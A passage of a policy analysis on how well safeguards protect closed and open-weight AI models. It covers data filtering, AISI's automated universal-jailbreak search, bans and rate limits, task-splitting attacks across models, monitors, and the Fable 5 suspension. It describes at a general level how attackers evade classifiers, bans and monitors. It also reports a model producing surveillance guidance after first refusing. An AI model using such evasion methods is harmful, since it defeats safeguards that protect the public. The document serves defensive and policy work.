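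Filtering has several known limits:

- **The user can supply the missing material.** O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt, for example through a search tool. Filtering is therefore less useful when the information is easy to find online and the user mainly needs help understanding it.
- **It doesn't always work.** Casper and colleagues report that one version of filtering was ineffective when applied to OpenAI's gpt-oss. Results have been good for whole fields of science or engineering, but poor for niche scientific topics and for simple tendencies such as producing offensive text.
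- **Larger models may need more of it.** A 6.9-billion-parameter model is tiny next to the leading open models. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need more extensive filtering. They might also work out some of the missing facts from what remains.
- **Mistakes are expensive.** A developer may not discover that the filter missed something until the end of a long training run, and might then have to start again.

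### Why biology is easier to protect than hacking

A company can sell a useful model that contains little information about how viruses become more contagious. Most customers want help with writing, programming or office work, and few would notice the gap. Researchers in medicine and public health would, but the company could offer them a model that includes this information through a controlled service.

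Hacking can't be separated from ordinary programming in this way. To repair a program, a model must understand how the program can fail, and attackers exploit the same failures. Bengio and colleagues use coding as their example of the conflict between safety and usefulness, because strong coding skills are highly valuable to legitimate users and also help with attacks. Casper and colleagues say it is still an open question whether filtering can limit harmful abilities so closely connected with beneficial ones. A developer could filter out hacking manuals, but a model that programs very well might work out much of their content. Removing enough programming material to prevent this would ruin the product.

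Hacking skills are probably also easier to restore through training. A computer can check whether an attack on a test program succeeded, so a model can practise thousands of times without an expert's help. In much of biology, the equivalent check is a laboratory experiment that takes days or weeks.

So an open developer could plausibly meet a robustness requirement for biological weapons by leaving the relevant knowledge out of the model, even though it has no control over the model after release. It has no comparable option for hacking, where AISI also kept finding universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's closed models. Open and closed models are therefore both least protected against hacking, although closed developers can still add monitoring and fix weaknesses after release.

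### Methods still unproven at full scale

Modular training might avoid the choice between a safe model and a useful one. The developer trains the model so that its knowledge of a dangerous subject collects in a separate part of the network. The developer then publishes the model without that part and can keep the complete version for vetted users. Joint research by Anthropic and AE Studio, which Amodei mentioned in July as a way to make open models safer, takes this approach. Unlike filtering, modular training wouldn't require the developer to train two models or give up the knowledge altogether.

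Tse and colleagues write that researchers have so far demonstrated this kind of separation only at small scale. The method also has the same difficulty with hacking as filtering does. If the skill of finding software flaws grows out of general programming ability, a developer may not be able to collect it in one part of the network, or the published model may relearn it quickly.

A second group of methods would use encryption or special hardware so that users could run or modify a model only after an authorised system unlocks it. Tse and colleagues call these ideas promising in concept but say nobody has demonstrated them on a frontier model. A model that needs permission to run would also lack some of what people value in open weights, including a freedom that Hugging Face's Delangue praised, to work without the developer's approval.

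Researchers have worked longer on tamper-resistant fine-tuning, which is meant to make removing a model's refusals take almost as much work as training the model again. Dombrowski and colleagues note that small changes in an attacker's training settings have defeated safeguards that their inventors described as tamper-resistant. Tse and colleagues add that the tests themselves can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. A regulator shouldn't rely on a developer's claim of tamper resistance until outsiders have tried hard to disprove it.

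Z.ai, which co-wrote the framework with Concordia AI, has an obvious interest in how rules treat open models. The framework presents the staged release of GLM-5.3 as an example of its advice in practice, without establishing whether the safeguards that followed were effective. But Z.ai's interest makes the framework's technical admissions more credible, since a company that publishes weights gains nothing by understating how well it can protect them.

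### Planning for the loss of all refusals

A developer can also assume that people will remove the refusals and ask whether the model would be safe enough without them. OpenAI did this before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* describes the work. OpenAI's researchers trained one version of the model to be as capable as possible at tasks related to creating biological threats, and let it browse the web. They trained another on hacking contests. The training was meant to add dangerous skills as well as remove refusals.

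Both versions still performed worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" danger level in biology and hacking. Compared with other open models, gpt-oss might have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but OpenAI judged that it didn't substantially advance the frontier and released it. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, by Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, reports that hundreds of versions without refusals have since appeared. If OpenAI's estimate was right, those versions added little danger, because the company had already assumed that people would make them.

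Özcan and colleagues say the approach seems sensible but criticise how OpenAI applied it. They argue that the comparison with existing models shifts as new models come out, and that OpenAI relied on its own framework with no outside oversight. DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks and published no comparable tests. Such a test also shows only what OpenAI's staff could get out of the model with the methods of 2025, while attackers can keep applying newer methods to the same weights for years.

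Still, a test like this gives open developers a fair way to satisfy a robustness requirement. They only have to prove that the model is tolerable without its safeguards, not that nobody can remove them. gpt-oss could plausibly have passed in 2025. GLM-5.3 would have more trouble passing on hacking, since Anthropic found that it builds exploits almost as often as a model Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release. Z.ai would have to argue that attackers could already get similar help elsewhere, or that the model helps defenders more than attackers.

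## What rate limits, monitoring and account bans add

Rate limits, monitoring and account bans make misuse of a closed model slower and more expensive, especially for someone who needs thousands of attempts. They are much less effective against an organisation with thousands of spare accounts or someone using a stolen account. They don't apply to anyone running a downloaded model on private hardware, so any protection these measures provide adds to the difference between open and closed release.

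### After a harmful request gets through

If a service's classifiers miss a request and a user gets help with a piece of malware, the company normally still has a record of the exchange, linked to an account. The record does not hinder the attacker at first, but anyone who later suspects the account can review all the requests made through it. To avoid this, an attacker needs false account details and a way to hide where the traffic comes from.

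Next, software and staff look for patterns across the account's requests. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, leads also come from partners and public sources. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian fraud ring after a tip from WhatsApp, as it reported in *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026). To pass this review, an attacker has to make weeks of requests look innocent when viewed together, which takes planning and slows the work.

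Rate limits cap how much an account can use a model in a given period, which slows attackers down. If the cap is 1,000 requests a day, an attack that needs 660,000 requests takes nearly two years on one account but about a week on 100 accounts.

A ban takes away the account and any money left in it. Anthropic tries to identify the organisation behind a group of suspicious accounts so that it can ban them together. It can also demand proof of identity from accounts that show signs of resale or of use from countries it doesn't serve, and it bans those that fail. To pass, an attacker needs a genuine identity document, either their own or somebody else's.

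Finally, the company can report what it knows to the authorities. Prosecution is the one penalty that could hurt an attacker far more than paying for a new account. It may deter a fraudster who lives within reach of the police, but it is unlikely to deter a government's intelligence service.

### AISI's automated attack

In the laboratory, the automated attack in AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking* found universal jailbreaks that took about $330 and 660,000 queries against Anthropic's classifiers, and about $210 and 800,000 queries against the classifier OpenAI used for GPT-5. At those prices, the result seems to support the double-standard objection.

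AISI ran the attack on accounts that the companies had exempted from bans, and it notes that repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on ordinary accounts. The attack improves by trial and error, which produces many blocked requests. An innocent user might trigger a classifier a few times by accident, but not thousands of times, so a company can set the ban threshold high enough to spare innocent users and still catch this kind of attack.

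Suppose, for illustration, that the company blocks half of the 660,000 queries and bans an account after 100 blocks, and that each account costs $5. The attacker would need 3,300 accounts, costing $16,500, which is 50 times the original bill for queries. The attack also takes skill. A researcher at a leading company needed several weeks to reproduce it, even with AISI's help.

AISI concludes that such attacks may be very difficult to stop just by improving classifiers that evaluate one exchange at a time. It recommends monitoring many exchanges together for suspicious patterns. Both companies have since developed defences against this particular attack.

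Bans are better at stopping people from finding a jailbreak than from using one they already have. Someone with a working jailbreak can open a new account and trigger few blocks, or sell it to others. The company then has to notice what the user is trying to do, which is much harder than counting blocked requests.

### What the companies' threat reports show

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) has the fullest recent evidence on enforcement. It covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026 but gives no total for banned accounts. Anthropic separately analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. It included only accounts with enough detail to study, so the real number of bans was higher.

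The September report gives some details of individual operations:

| Operation | Accounts | Scale or duration | After the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform giving virologists covert access to Claude | Not stated | Served dozens of researchers | Operator back within days |
| Alibaba training its models on Claude's outputs | Nearly 5,000 in the first group | Over 151 million exchanges, May to July 2026 | Moved quickly to a second group of accounts |
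| Hacker attacking European political organisations | Stolen access keys | Ran for a month | No return reported |
| Fake news aimed at rural Bangladesh | 29 | At least 1,500 headlines | Anthropic expects attempts to return |
| Iranian domestic surveillance units | 16 | Claimed to have profiled 6,388 people in a year | No return reported |

The virology platform is the most worrying case of a banned user returning. In May 2026 Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research to make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators traced the request to a platform that served researchers in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that relayed the traffic, and informed other AI companies and governments. Within weeks the operator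 was developing the platform again through ordinary subscriptions under new identities. Claude later gave editorial help with the chikungunya research. Anthropic does not claim that the scientists intended harm.

Investigators have less time to notice a hacking attack than a biological project, which usually takes months of laboratory work. The hacker in the table got inside at least 14 of 42 targeted organisations during that month. In another case, criminals went from one stolen credential to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. A review that takes days is too slow to prevent a break-in like that, although it may prevent the next one.

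Some bans did come early. Anthropic banned a commercial surveillance operation during its pilot stage and removed several propaganda networks before they had built an audience. OpenAI's evidence of early enforcement is thinner. In June, OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two groups of accounts, probably run from China, that had produced propaganda about data centres and tariffs. OpenAI banned both groups but didn't publish how many accounts there were or how long they had been active. Most of their posts got little or no response, though OpenAI doesn't attribute this to the bans.

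OpenAI's newest report, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, covers a Russian and an Iranian campaign. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, notes that the Russians had set up a fake research centre in Latin America, and that unwitting local employees had apparently written much of its material themselves. Banning the accounts removed one tool but left the rest of the organisation in place. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) also describes a propaganda operation, probably Russian, that had resumed after earlier action against it.

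These reports record only the misuse that the companies caught. Anthropic adds that its cases are the most notable and novel ones it found and "aren't typical misuse". These cases can't show what share of misusers the company catches, because nobody knows how many it missed. They also can't show how often banned users return, since an ordinary fraudster who gave up after one ban wouldn't be notable enough to include.

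### Cheap accounts and stolen ones

Defenders of open weights can fairly answer that a banned user can open another account. Alibaba's case shows that a large organisation can acquire more accounts than the 3,300 in the example above, although it did not involve weapons or hacking attacks. Smaller operators can also keep opening accounts. One malware developer used temporary email addresses to open ChatGPT accounts for single sessions, making small improvements to the code each time, according to Cybersecurity Help's *OpenAI bans accounts linked to Russian and Chinese threat actors*. Reviewers have almost no history to examine when an account exists for only one session.

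Stolen access is even harder to deal with. Businesses connect their software to a model with an API key, which works like a password, and criminals collect keys that businesses have left exposed in apps and public code. The thief's requests appear under a real customer's name, and the customer pays for them. The hacker who attacked European political organisations switched between stolen keys so that the traffic blended in with the key owners' own.

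Companies can respond by recognising returning users by their behaviour instead of their names. Anthropic used the Bangladeshi operator's habits to build detectors for any new accounts, and OpenAI blocked new registrations by the Cambodian ring, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign*. This works best against people who keep doing the same thing, because someone who comes back with a different project may look like a new customer.

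Cheap accounts weaken bans but do not make them useless. A hobbyist with one credit card may well give up after a ban or two. Those who persist are disproportionately governments, companies and organised criminals, some of whom could also run a large open-weight model themselves.

### Splitting the work

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, measured how well an attacker with a strong, guarded model and a weak one with no effective safeguards can complete a harmful task by splitting it into harmless-looking questions. They wrote 50 multiple-choice biology questions that guarded models usually refused and weak models usually got wrong. Asked directly, GPT-5 got about 1 per cent right, because it refused nearly all of them. A small open-weight model got 51 per cent right by splitting each question into harmless-looking parts and combining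 GPT-5's replies.

Splitting made less difference to models that refused less. Gemini 2.5 Pro already got 65 per cent right when asked directly, and ordinary jailbreaks raised its score more than splitting did. Answering exam questions correctly also falls far short of building a working weapon. Still, the small model split the questions without knowing the answers, so the attacker may not need to be an expert either.

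Brown and colleagues then tested whether a monitor could spot the attack. They measured the chance that it rated a randomly chosen harmful case as more suspicious than a harmless one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A large model that rated each request separately scored 0.71. When it was given up to 30 of a user's most suspicious requests together, it scored 0.86. A smaller monitor trained on examples of the attack improved only from 0.76 to 0.79.

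This supports AISI's advice to look across requests, but attackers can adapt. When they mixed in many harmless questions, the monitors raised far more false alarms. The method also assumes the company can trace all the requests to one person, which temporary accounts are meant to prevent.

False alarms matter because misusers are rare. Suppose a service has a million users, 100 of whom are planning serious harm. A monitor that flags 90 per cent of the misusers and 1 per cent of everyone else will flag 90 misusers and about 10,000 innocent people. The company can't reasonably ban everyone it flags, so it needs investigators or a milder step such as an identity check.

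Anthropic's cases suggest that splitting works in practice too. Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian malware developer, but its safeguards were less consistent when the developer spread the work over smaller sessions. A group in northern Yemen also divided its work on guidance software for rockets and missiles. The safeguards blocked many but not all of the group's requests. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and had built a simulation toolkit that worked without Claude.

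### Sharing the work between models

Some attackers send their most incriminating requests to other models. The virology platform's developers built a system that sent a competitor's model the questions Claude would refuse. Staff at Z.ai, which Anthropic calls Zhipu, tried to use Fable 5 to train their own model in hacking, then switched to an older Claude model and another American company's leading model because those had weaker safeguards.

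Companies can reduce this problem by sharing what they find. A tip from OpenAI about an operator who had returned to its service led Anthropic to a propaganda campaign in Kenya. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) also acknowledges that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of their work.

Open-weight models can make misuse of closed models harder to detect. An attacker can use an open model on a private computer for the obviously harmful parts of a project and ask the closed model only for the parts that look harmless. The closed model's provider then sees fewer signs of misuse, and no other company has a record of the rest. An open release can therefore add risk even if the open model couldn't complete the harmful project alone.

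That is a limited point against open release. The model Brown and colleagues used for the splitting had only 7 billion parameters, and anyone can already download it. A new open model makes this problem worse only if it can do a harmful part of the work that existing open models can't.

### Requests that nobody keeps

Some business customers use closed models under zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't store the content of their requests. A hospital or law firm may have good reasons to want this. Classifiers can still block a request as it arrives, but investigators can't later read what a user asked over several months.

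The virology platform used such a service to hide its content, and after the bans its users still reached Claude through partners with the same arrangement. So a closed model can have much less monitoring than its developer's general policy suggests, particularly when a customer uses it through another company. Anthropic now considers data retention and checks on users' institutions necessary for safe access to advanced biology. A regulator that gives a developer credit for monitoring should ask how much traffic the developer can review.

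Outsiders can do little to check how well these measures work. Anthropic writes the threat reports listed on its transparency page and decides which cases to publish. The reports include embarrassing failures. In one, Claude refused to write a report for Chinese security officials, but when asked again it produced guidance that named ten private citizens for "control". Such admissions make the reports more believable, but the reports may still leave out other cases.

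### Identity checks and tiered access

Closed developers' best answer to cheap accounts is to require a verified identity for valuable access. When Anthropic brought Fable 5 back, it said it expected to block high-risk security work, such as writing exploits and testing a client's defences by breaking in, until it had better ways to limit this work to "known good actors". Its Cyber Verification Program now offers vetted users three levels of access. Anthropic also concluded from its own cases that trusted-user programmes are the only safe way to offer advanced biology capabilities.

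Verification makes the other measures work better. A ban applies to a person instead of an email address, and the company can connect requests from different sessions, which the monitor tested by Brown and colleagues requires. The company also doesn't have to guess a stranger's purpose from the wording of a technical question.

Criminals can also get around identity checks. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking criminal operation that defeated automated identity checks at other online businesses and hijacked the sessions of real people who had just passed them. Someone with a stolen API key avoids the check altogether, since the key's owner may already have passed it. Vetting is even harder when applicants are who they say they are. Several of the biology cases involved working scientists with plausible research aims, so the company would have to judge the research and the institution behind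 it.

Tiered access adds paperwork and delay, but it lets a closed developer leave ordinary uses open to everyone and limit dangerous ones to a few thousand people. No developer can do this with published weights.

### Data that would show whether bans work

A ban reduces harm if the person gives up, loses important time or has to settle for a much worse tool. It merely moves the harm if the same work continues elsewhere. Today's threat reports rarely show which of these happened, but companies and regulators could collect data that would:

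- For each operation, companies could report the dates of the first harmful request and of the ban, and what the user obtained in between.
- They could report how many banned users they found again within, say, 90 days. The black-market price of accounts would help too, since a rising price would suggest that replacements are getting harder to find.
- Companies could compare records to see how many people banned by one of them soon turn up at another.
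- Testers could run staged misuse from ordinary accounts without warning the company's investigators, and measure how long they last. This would also measure what the company misses, and AISI could repeat its automated attack in the same way.

Tips from outsiders can also give a rough estimate of undetected misuse. Suppose a company's own monitoring finds 80 operations in a year, outsiders identify 50, and 20 are on both lists. The company found 40 per cent of the operations that outsiders identified. If that rate holds for all misuse, there were about 200 operations, and nobody noticed 90 of them. The true number is probably higher, because careful operators tend to avoid both kinds of detection.

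Misuse that moves to downloaded models would be the hardest to measure. One consultant used Claude to design a phone-surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant's account didn't stop it. OpenAI reports that China's strategy for covert online operations emphasises locally run Chinese open-weight models, though the two groups OpenAI banned in June had used ChatGPT. Police and security firms could record which models they find on seized computers and attackers' servers. If downloaded models became much more common there after a wave of bans, that would be evidence that the bans had moved some misuse to models that providers can't monitor.

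## What patching and withdrawal add

Anthropic took Claude Fable 5 offline in June 2026, three days after its release, because of a reported jailbreak. Within three weeks, it trained a filter against the jailbreak and restored access to the model. A developer cannot withdraw or patch weights that people have already downloaded. But Anthropic acted under a government order, its fix covered only one technique, and the new filter blocked harmless programming work more often. In Anthropic's own tests, an open-weight model already in circulation could do what the jailbreak had unlocked.

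### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the two share one underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to a few trusted organisations for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* says that testers from the US government, AISI, private companies and Anthropic had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. The Miami Herald reported, citing a person close to the company, that the government had approved the release.

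Researchers at Amazon then found a way past the safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. According to the think tank CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), the government had never before used export-control powers to restrict an AI model.

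Over the next two weeks, Anthropic reviewed the finding with Amazon and the government and trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99 per cent of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the service notifies the user and passes the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The government let some American organisations use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide on 1 July.

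### How far to trust the account

Most of the technical detail comes from Anthropic, which had a commercial reason to present the jailbreak as minor. The company reports that researchers at CAISI, the US government's testing centre, tried both the old and the new safeguards and "agree that they are extraordinarily strong". Officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations, according to Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Some later accounts overstate what CAISI confirmed. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* credits it with verifying the 99 per cent figure, but Anthropic's post attributes only the general verdict to CAISI.

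In CNAS's less favourable account, researchers at several other companies had also jailbroken the model, and the government stepped in when Anthropic did not immediately fix the fault and disable access. Anthropic says that the order gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. On 26 June, CNAS wrote that the severity of the jailbreak was still contested.

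Outside experts have partly backed Anthropic. Katie Moussouris, who founded Microsoft's first bug bounty programme, read the research and concluded that the model had only done the finding, fixing and testing that defenders need from it every day. However, she got the research from Anthropic and had opposed the controls from the start. Dozens of security practitioners signed an open letter making a case similar to hers, according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They wrote that other models, including Kimi, could reproduce the results.

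The government's worry was still reasonable given what it knew. The Center for AI Safety points out that Anthropic had itself judged the model too dangerous to release to the public without strict safeguards, so Fable's safety depended on them. An official who learned that someone had got past them in three days could not easily tell how much further the method would go. CNAS adds that, according to Anthropic's documentation, AISI took only hours to develop a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5, and days to extend it to longer tasks. Anthropic maintained that nobody had found a universal jailbreak, and FAR.AI's cheap automated search found none after the relaunch either.

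### What each side can take from it

Supporters of stricter rules on open weights emphasize that Anthropic stopped all use of Fable 5 before it began working on the repair. As a result, the public could exploit the weakness for about three days. If the model had stayed online until the new classifier was ready, that period would have been about three weeks. Withdrawal therefore protects people even before a developer knows how to fix the problem.

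The government could also still restrict the model after the relaunch. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, reporting for Reuters, saw the letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls. Anthropic had agreed to work on protocols for current and future models and to report malicious activity, and Lutnick reserved the right to require a licence again if the company broke its commitments. A government can similarly threaten the developer of an open-weight model, but carrying out the threat would not affect the copies people already have.

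Defenders of open weights can point out that the repair achieved little here. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could all identify the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report, and the new classifier passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. Eight models, including Kimi and the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration of how to exploit one of the vulnerabilities. The government did nothing about Kimi, an open-weight model, so it applied a stricter standard to a closed model than to an open one already in circulation with the same demonstrated ability.

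An innocent explanation for the difference in treatment is that the government feared the jailbreak might lead to Mythos 5's much greater abilities, which Kimi K2.7 didn't have, and no order could have recalled Kimi anyway. But that explanation doesn't help a security team that lost its best tool for nearly three weeks while attackers kept theirs. Moussouris argues in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that the controls did nothing to slow attackers who use open-weight and foreign models.

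Moussouris has the same complaint about the repair. Anthropic admits that the new classifier flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging, and Moussouris replies that such coding and debugging are the daily work of defence. Anthropic had already set Fable's filters to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, so the repair made an existing problem worse. Resilient Cyber's article reports an example of that problem, in which the service switched from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8 while its author was looking up published research on jailbreaks.

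A closed developer can also correct this kind of mistake. In August Anthropic described rewriting the rules for Fable's biology classifier, with advice from inside and outside experts, and retraining it to allow more harmless work. The company says it checked that the new version still generally caught dangerous requests. Being able to change the filters after release therefore helps ordinary customers too, although they have to wait for the company to act.

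The power to withdraw a model is also less useful if its owner doesn't want to use it. Anthropic objected that a narrow jailbreak shouldn't be grounds for recalling a product used by hundreds of millions of people, and that this standard would halt nearly all new releases by leading companies. Companies also have a financial reason to resist withdrawal. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of a model's enormous training cost in its first few months, before rivals catch up. A company therefore has the strongest reason to keep a model on sale while people are still finding its early faults. When regulators give a closed release credit for being reversible, they should ask who can order a withdrawal and on what evidence.

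### A severity scale for jailbreaks

The dispute over Fable 5 was partly about whether the jailbreak mattered, and no agreed way of answering that existed. After the relaunch Anthropic published a draft scale for hacking jailbreaks, which it had been developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It scores each jailbreak on four criteria:

| Criterion | What it measures | What earns a low score |
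|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have | Other available tools or models can do the same |
| Breadth | How many kinds of target or task it works on | It works on a single vulnerability |
| Ease of weaponisation | How little effort and skill with AI models it takes to turn the jailbreak into an attack | It needs skilled prompting and many retries |
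| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | It took months of specialist work, or a trusted finder kept it secret |

The total gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. If the capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0, however broad or easy it is. Assessors can raise the result, for example when a fix is unlikely soon, but they can't lower it.

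The scale helps sort the evidence for the double-standard objection. A jailbreak supports the objection to the extent that, like an open model with its refusals removed, it gives the public broad help that takes little skill to get and goes beyond existing tools. If Anthropic's tests are right, the Amazon jailbreak gave no capability gain and would score CJS-0. AISI found broad, universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 Sol but reported them privately, so they would score low on discoverability. The jailbreaks FAR.AI found in Grok 4.5 are better evidence because they were broad and came mostly from public techniques. Their capability gain is uncertain, since FAR.AI didn't check whether the answers were correct.

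Anthropic designed the scale for jailbreaks, but the same criteria can describe an open-weight model that someone has altered to remove its refusals. The altered copy helps with almost anything, needs no special prompting and is free to download, so it would score at or near the top on three criteria. Its rating then depends almost entirely on capability gain. If other available tools can already do everything the model can, it gets CJS-0. If it can do something new and dangerous, it would rank near the top of the scale, and assessors could raise its level further because nobody can repair the copies.

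Capability gain depends on when a jailbreak is assessed. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to the flaw before any other tool could find it would have been serious. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every security scanner detects the flaw. This makes sense as a measure of marginal risk, but the score can fall while the total danger rises. Suppose a closed model is the only one that can break into a certain kind of system, and a jailbreak of it scores CJS-3. If another developer then publishes the weights of an equally capable model, the jailbreak drops to CJS-0, although attackers are now better off than before. An open release can therefore make the safeguards on closed models look unimportant. A regulator who cares about residual risk needs to know the total danger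 as well as the CJS level.

The scale also leaves out where a model is running. Resilient Cyber notes that the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in a model that controls a company's live systems than in a customer-service chatbot. As a warning, it cites the scoring system for ordinary software flaws that inspired Anthropic's. American government agencies based their repair deadlines on those scores for years, until a new directive told them to consider factors such as whether anyone was exploiting the flaw.

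Resilient Cyber also objects that the companies whose models are being graded are writing the scale. Its author helped found a rival scoring project and so has a stake, but the objection is fair. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency reproduce each reported jailbreak and test it on other companies' models. CNAS's four criteria overlap with Anthropic's but add "depth", meaning whether a jailbreak works only in a single exchange or also over a long task that the model carries out by itself. This would be useful because a jailbreak that works once may fail over the many steps of a hacking campaign, as happened in OpenAI's tests.

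### Getting faults to the people who can fix them

A company finds some faults through its own testing and others in users' records. Finding faults in those records is one reason Anthropic requires customers of Fable 5 to let it keep their data for 30 days. A company relies on outsiders to find the rest, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe a system that discourages outsiders from reporting them.

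As of August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers with a dedicated way to report jailbreaks. Their reward programmes for jailbreaks related to weapons of mass destruction accept selected researchers, who must sign agreements not to disclose their findings, even after the company has fixed the fault. It is unclear whether these researchers may warn another company whose model has the same weakness. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) exclude jailbreaks from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google pointed outsiders to the feedback buttons in its products, which have no place to describe how a jailbreak works.

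In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI's safety address about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply. The following July, FAR.AI still found universal jailbreaks for chemical weapons in xAI's newest model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that companies may prefer not to acknowledge such reports because a written record could later help someone sue them for negligence. Companies also grade the reports themselves and like to advertise that their models withstood testing.

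Anthropic's channel for reporting Fable 5 jailbreaks that enable hacking is much better. Anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish the finding after agreeing the timing with Anthropic. The company doesn't pay for reports, but it has promised to monitor its main channels around the clock and to start on countermeasures immediately in the most severe cases. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to the pressure of the government's order, since Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks involving biological and chemical weapons remains closed. If they are right, the suspension improved the company's ability to repair later faults, whatever one thinks of the reason for it.

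These arrangements also distort the public evidence. A company that stops its testers from publishing will appear to have fewer jailbreaks than one that lets them publish, so simple counts are weak evidence for either side. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would grade reports, alert every affected company and publish how long each took to fix its models. The software industry has had such a body since 1988. Repair times would particularly help a regulator decide how much credit to give a closed developer for being able to patch.

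### How much one repair covers

Google has argued that a reporting programme isn't the right solution for jailbreaks because fixing them takes long efforts across several disciplines. *Rapid Response* (2024) gives grounds for more optimism. The researchers started with a few examples of a new jailbreak, had an AI system generate many similar ones, and trained a filter on the results. The filter made both the jailbreaks it was trained on and related ones substantially less likely to succeed, with only a modest increase in the number of harmless requests blocked. The models and attacks of 2024 are out of date, but the experiment shows that a fix can cover more than the exact wording someone reported.

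Covering every combination of known techniques is much harder. FAR.AI's toolkit allows so many combinations that a company that blocks one successful one may leave thousands of others. Anthropic's figure of over 99 per cent applies to "the specific technique" in Amazon's report, so it doesn't show how well the new classifier works against someone who knows about the repair and changes their approach. Outsiders would have to attack the repaired model again to find out, as AISI repeatedly did with GPT-5.6 Sol, succeeding each time.

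Patching cannot remove every jailbreak. Resilient Cyber reports that Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved in 2026 that no finite set of such safeguards can withstand every possible prompt. No model, open or closed, could therefore meet a legal standard of perfect robustness. But the proof shows only that a successful prompt exists, and an attacker still has to find it. Patching is worthwhile if each repair makes the next jailbreak take longer to find, and AISI's timings of its own attacks suggest that sustained work on safeguards can add this time.

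### Old copies of open models

Developers have little time to recall an open-weight model. In 2024, Microsoft researchers published WizardLM 2, and the company deleted it a few hours later because the researchers had skipped a required test for toxic output. By then several people had downloaded the model and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Nobody showed that WizardLM 2 was dangerous, but if Fable 5 had been open-weight, three days would have been ample time for copies to spread beyond anyone's control.

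Careful businesses may switch to a better-protected version if the developer publishes one. People who want a model without refusals have no reason to switch, and they already have many to choose from. Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026) reports that by May 2026 Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 models stripped of refusals by one popular method, up from about 600 in 2024. Many are probably variants of the same few models, so the figure is better evidence of demand for such models than of the danger they pose.

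Old copies of an open-weight model become less useful for hacking as defenders fix the flaws it can find. This partly makes up for being unable to recall them, provided that defenders keep up. It helps much less with biological weapons, because a correct method for making a pathogen more dangerous still works after a newer model comes out.

Casper and colleagues recommend staged release as a partial answer. The developer first offers limited access, watches for unexpected uses, and can improve the safeguards or change its plans before publishing the weights. Z.ai's delay of about two weeks for GLM-5.3 was a short version of this. The Amazon jailbreak came to light within three days, so even a brief stage can expose some faults while the developer can still withdraw the model. However, users who can reach a model only through the developer's service can't change its weights, which is the attack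 that matters most after an open release. The developer would have to test this itself, or give the weights to trusted testers, before publishing them.

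## What partial protection is worth

Imperfect safeguards on a closed model can prevent most of the harm it would otherwise cause, but only until attackers can get an equally capable model without safeguards. Open-weight models currently catch up with the best public closed ones in roughly three to seven months, so safeguards on closed models mainly delay misuse. Defenders can use the delay to fix vulnerable software, but it is less useful against biological weapons.

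### Counting the harm

The expected harm from releasing a model is

H = N × s × (1 − d) × u

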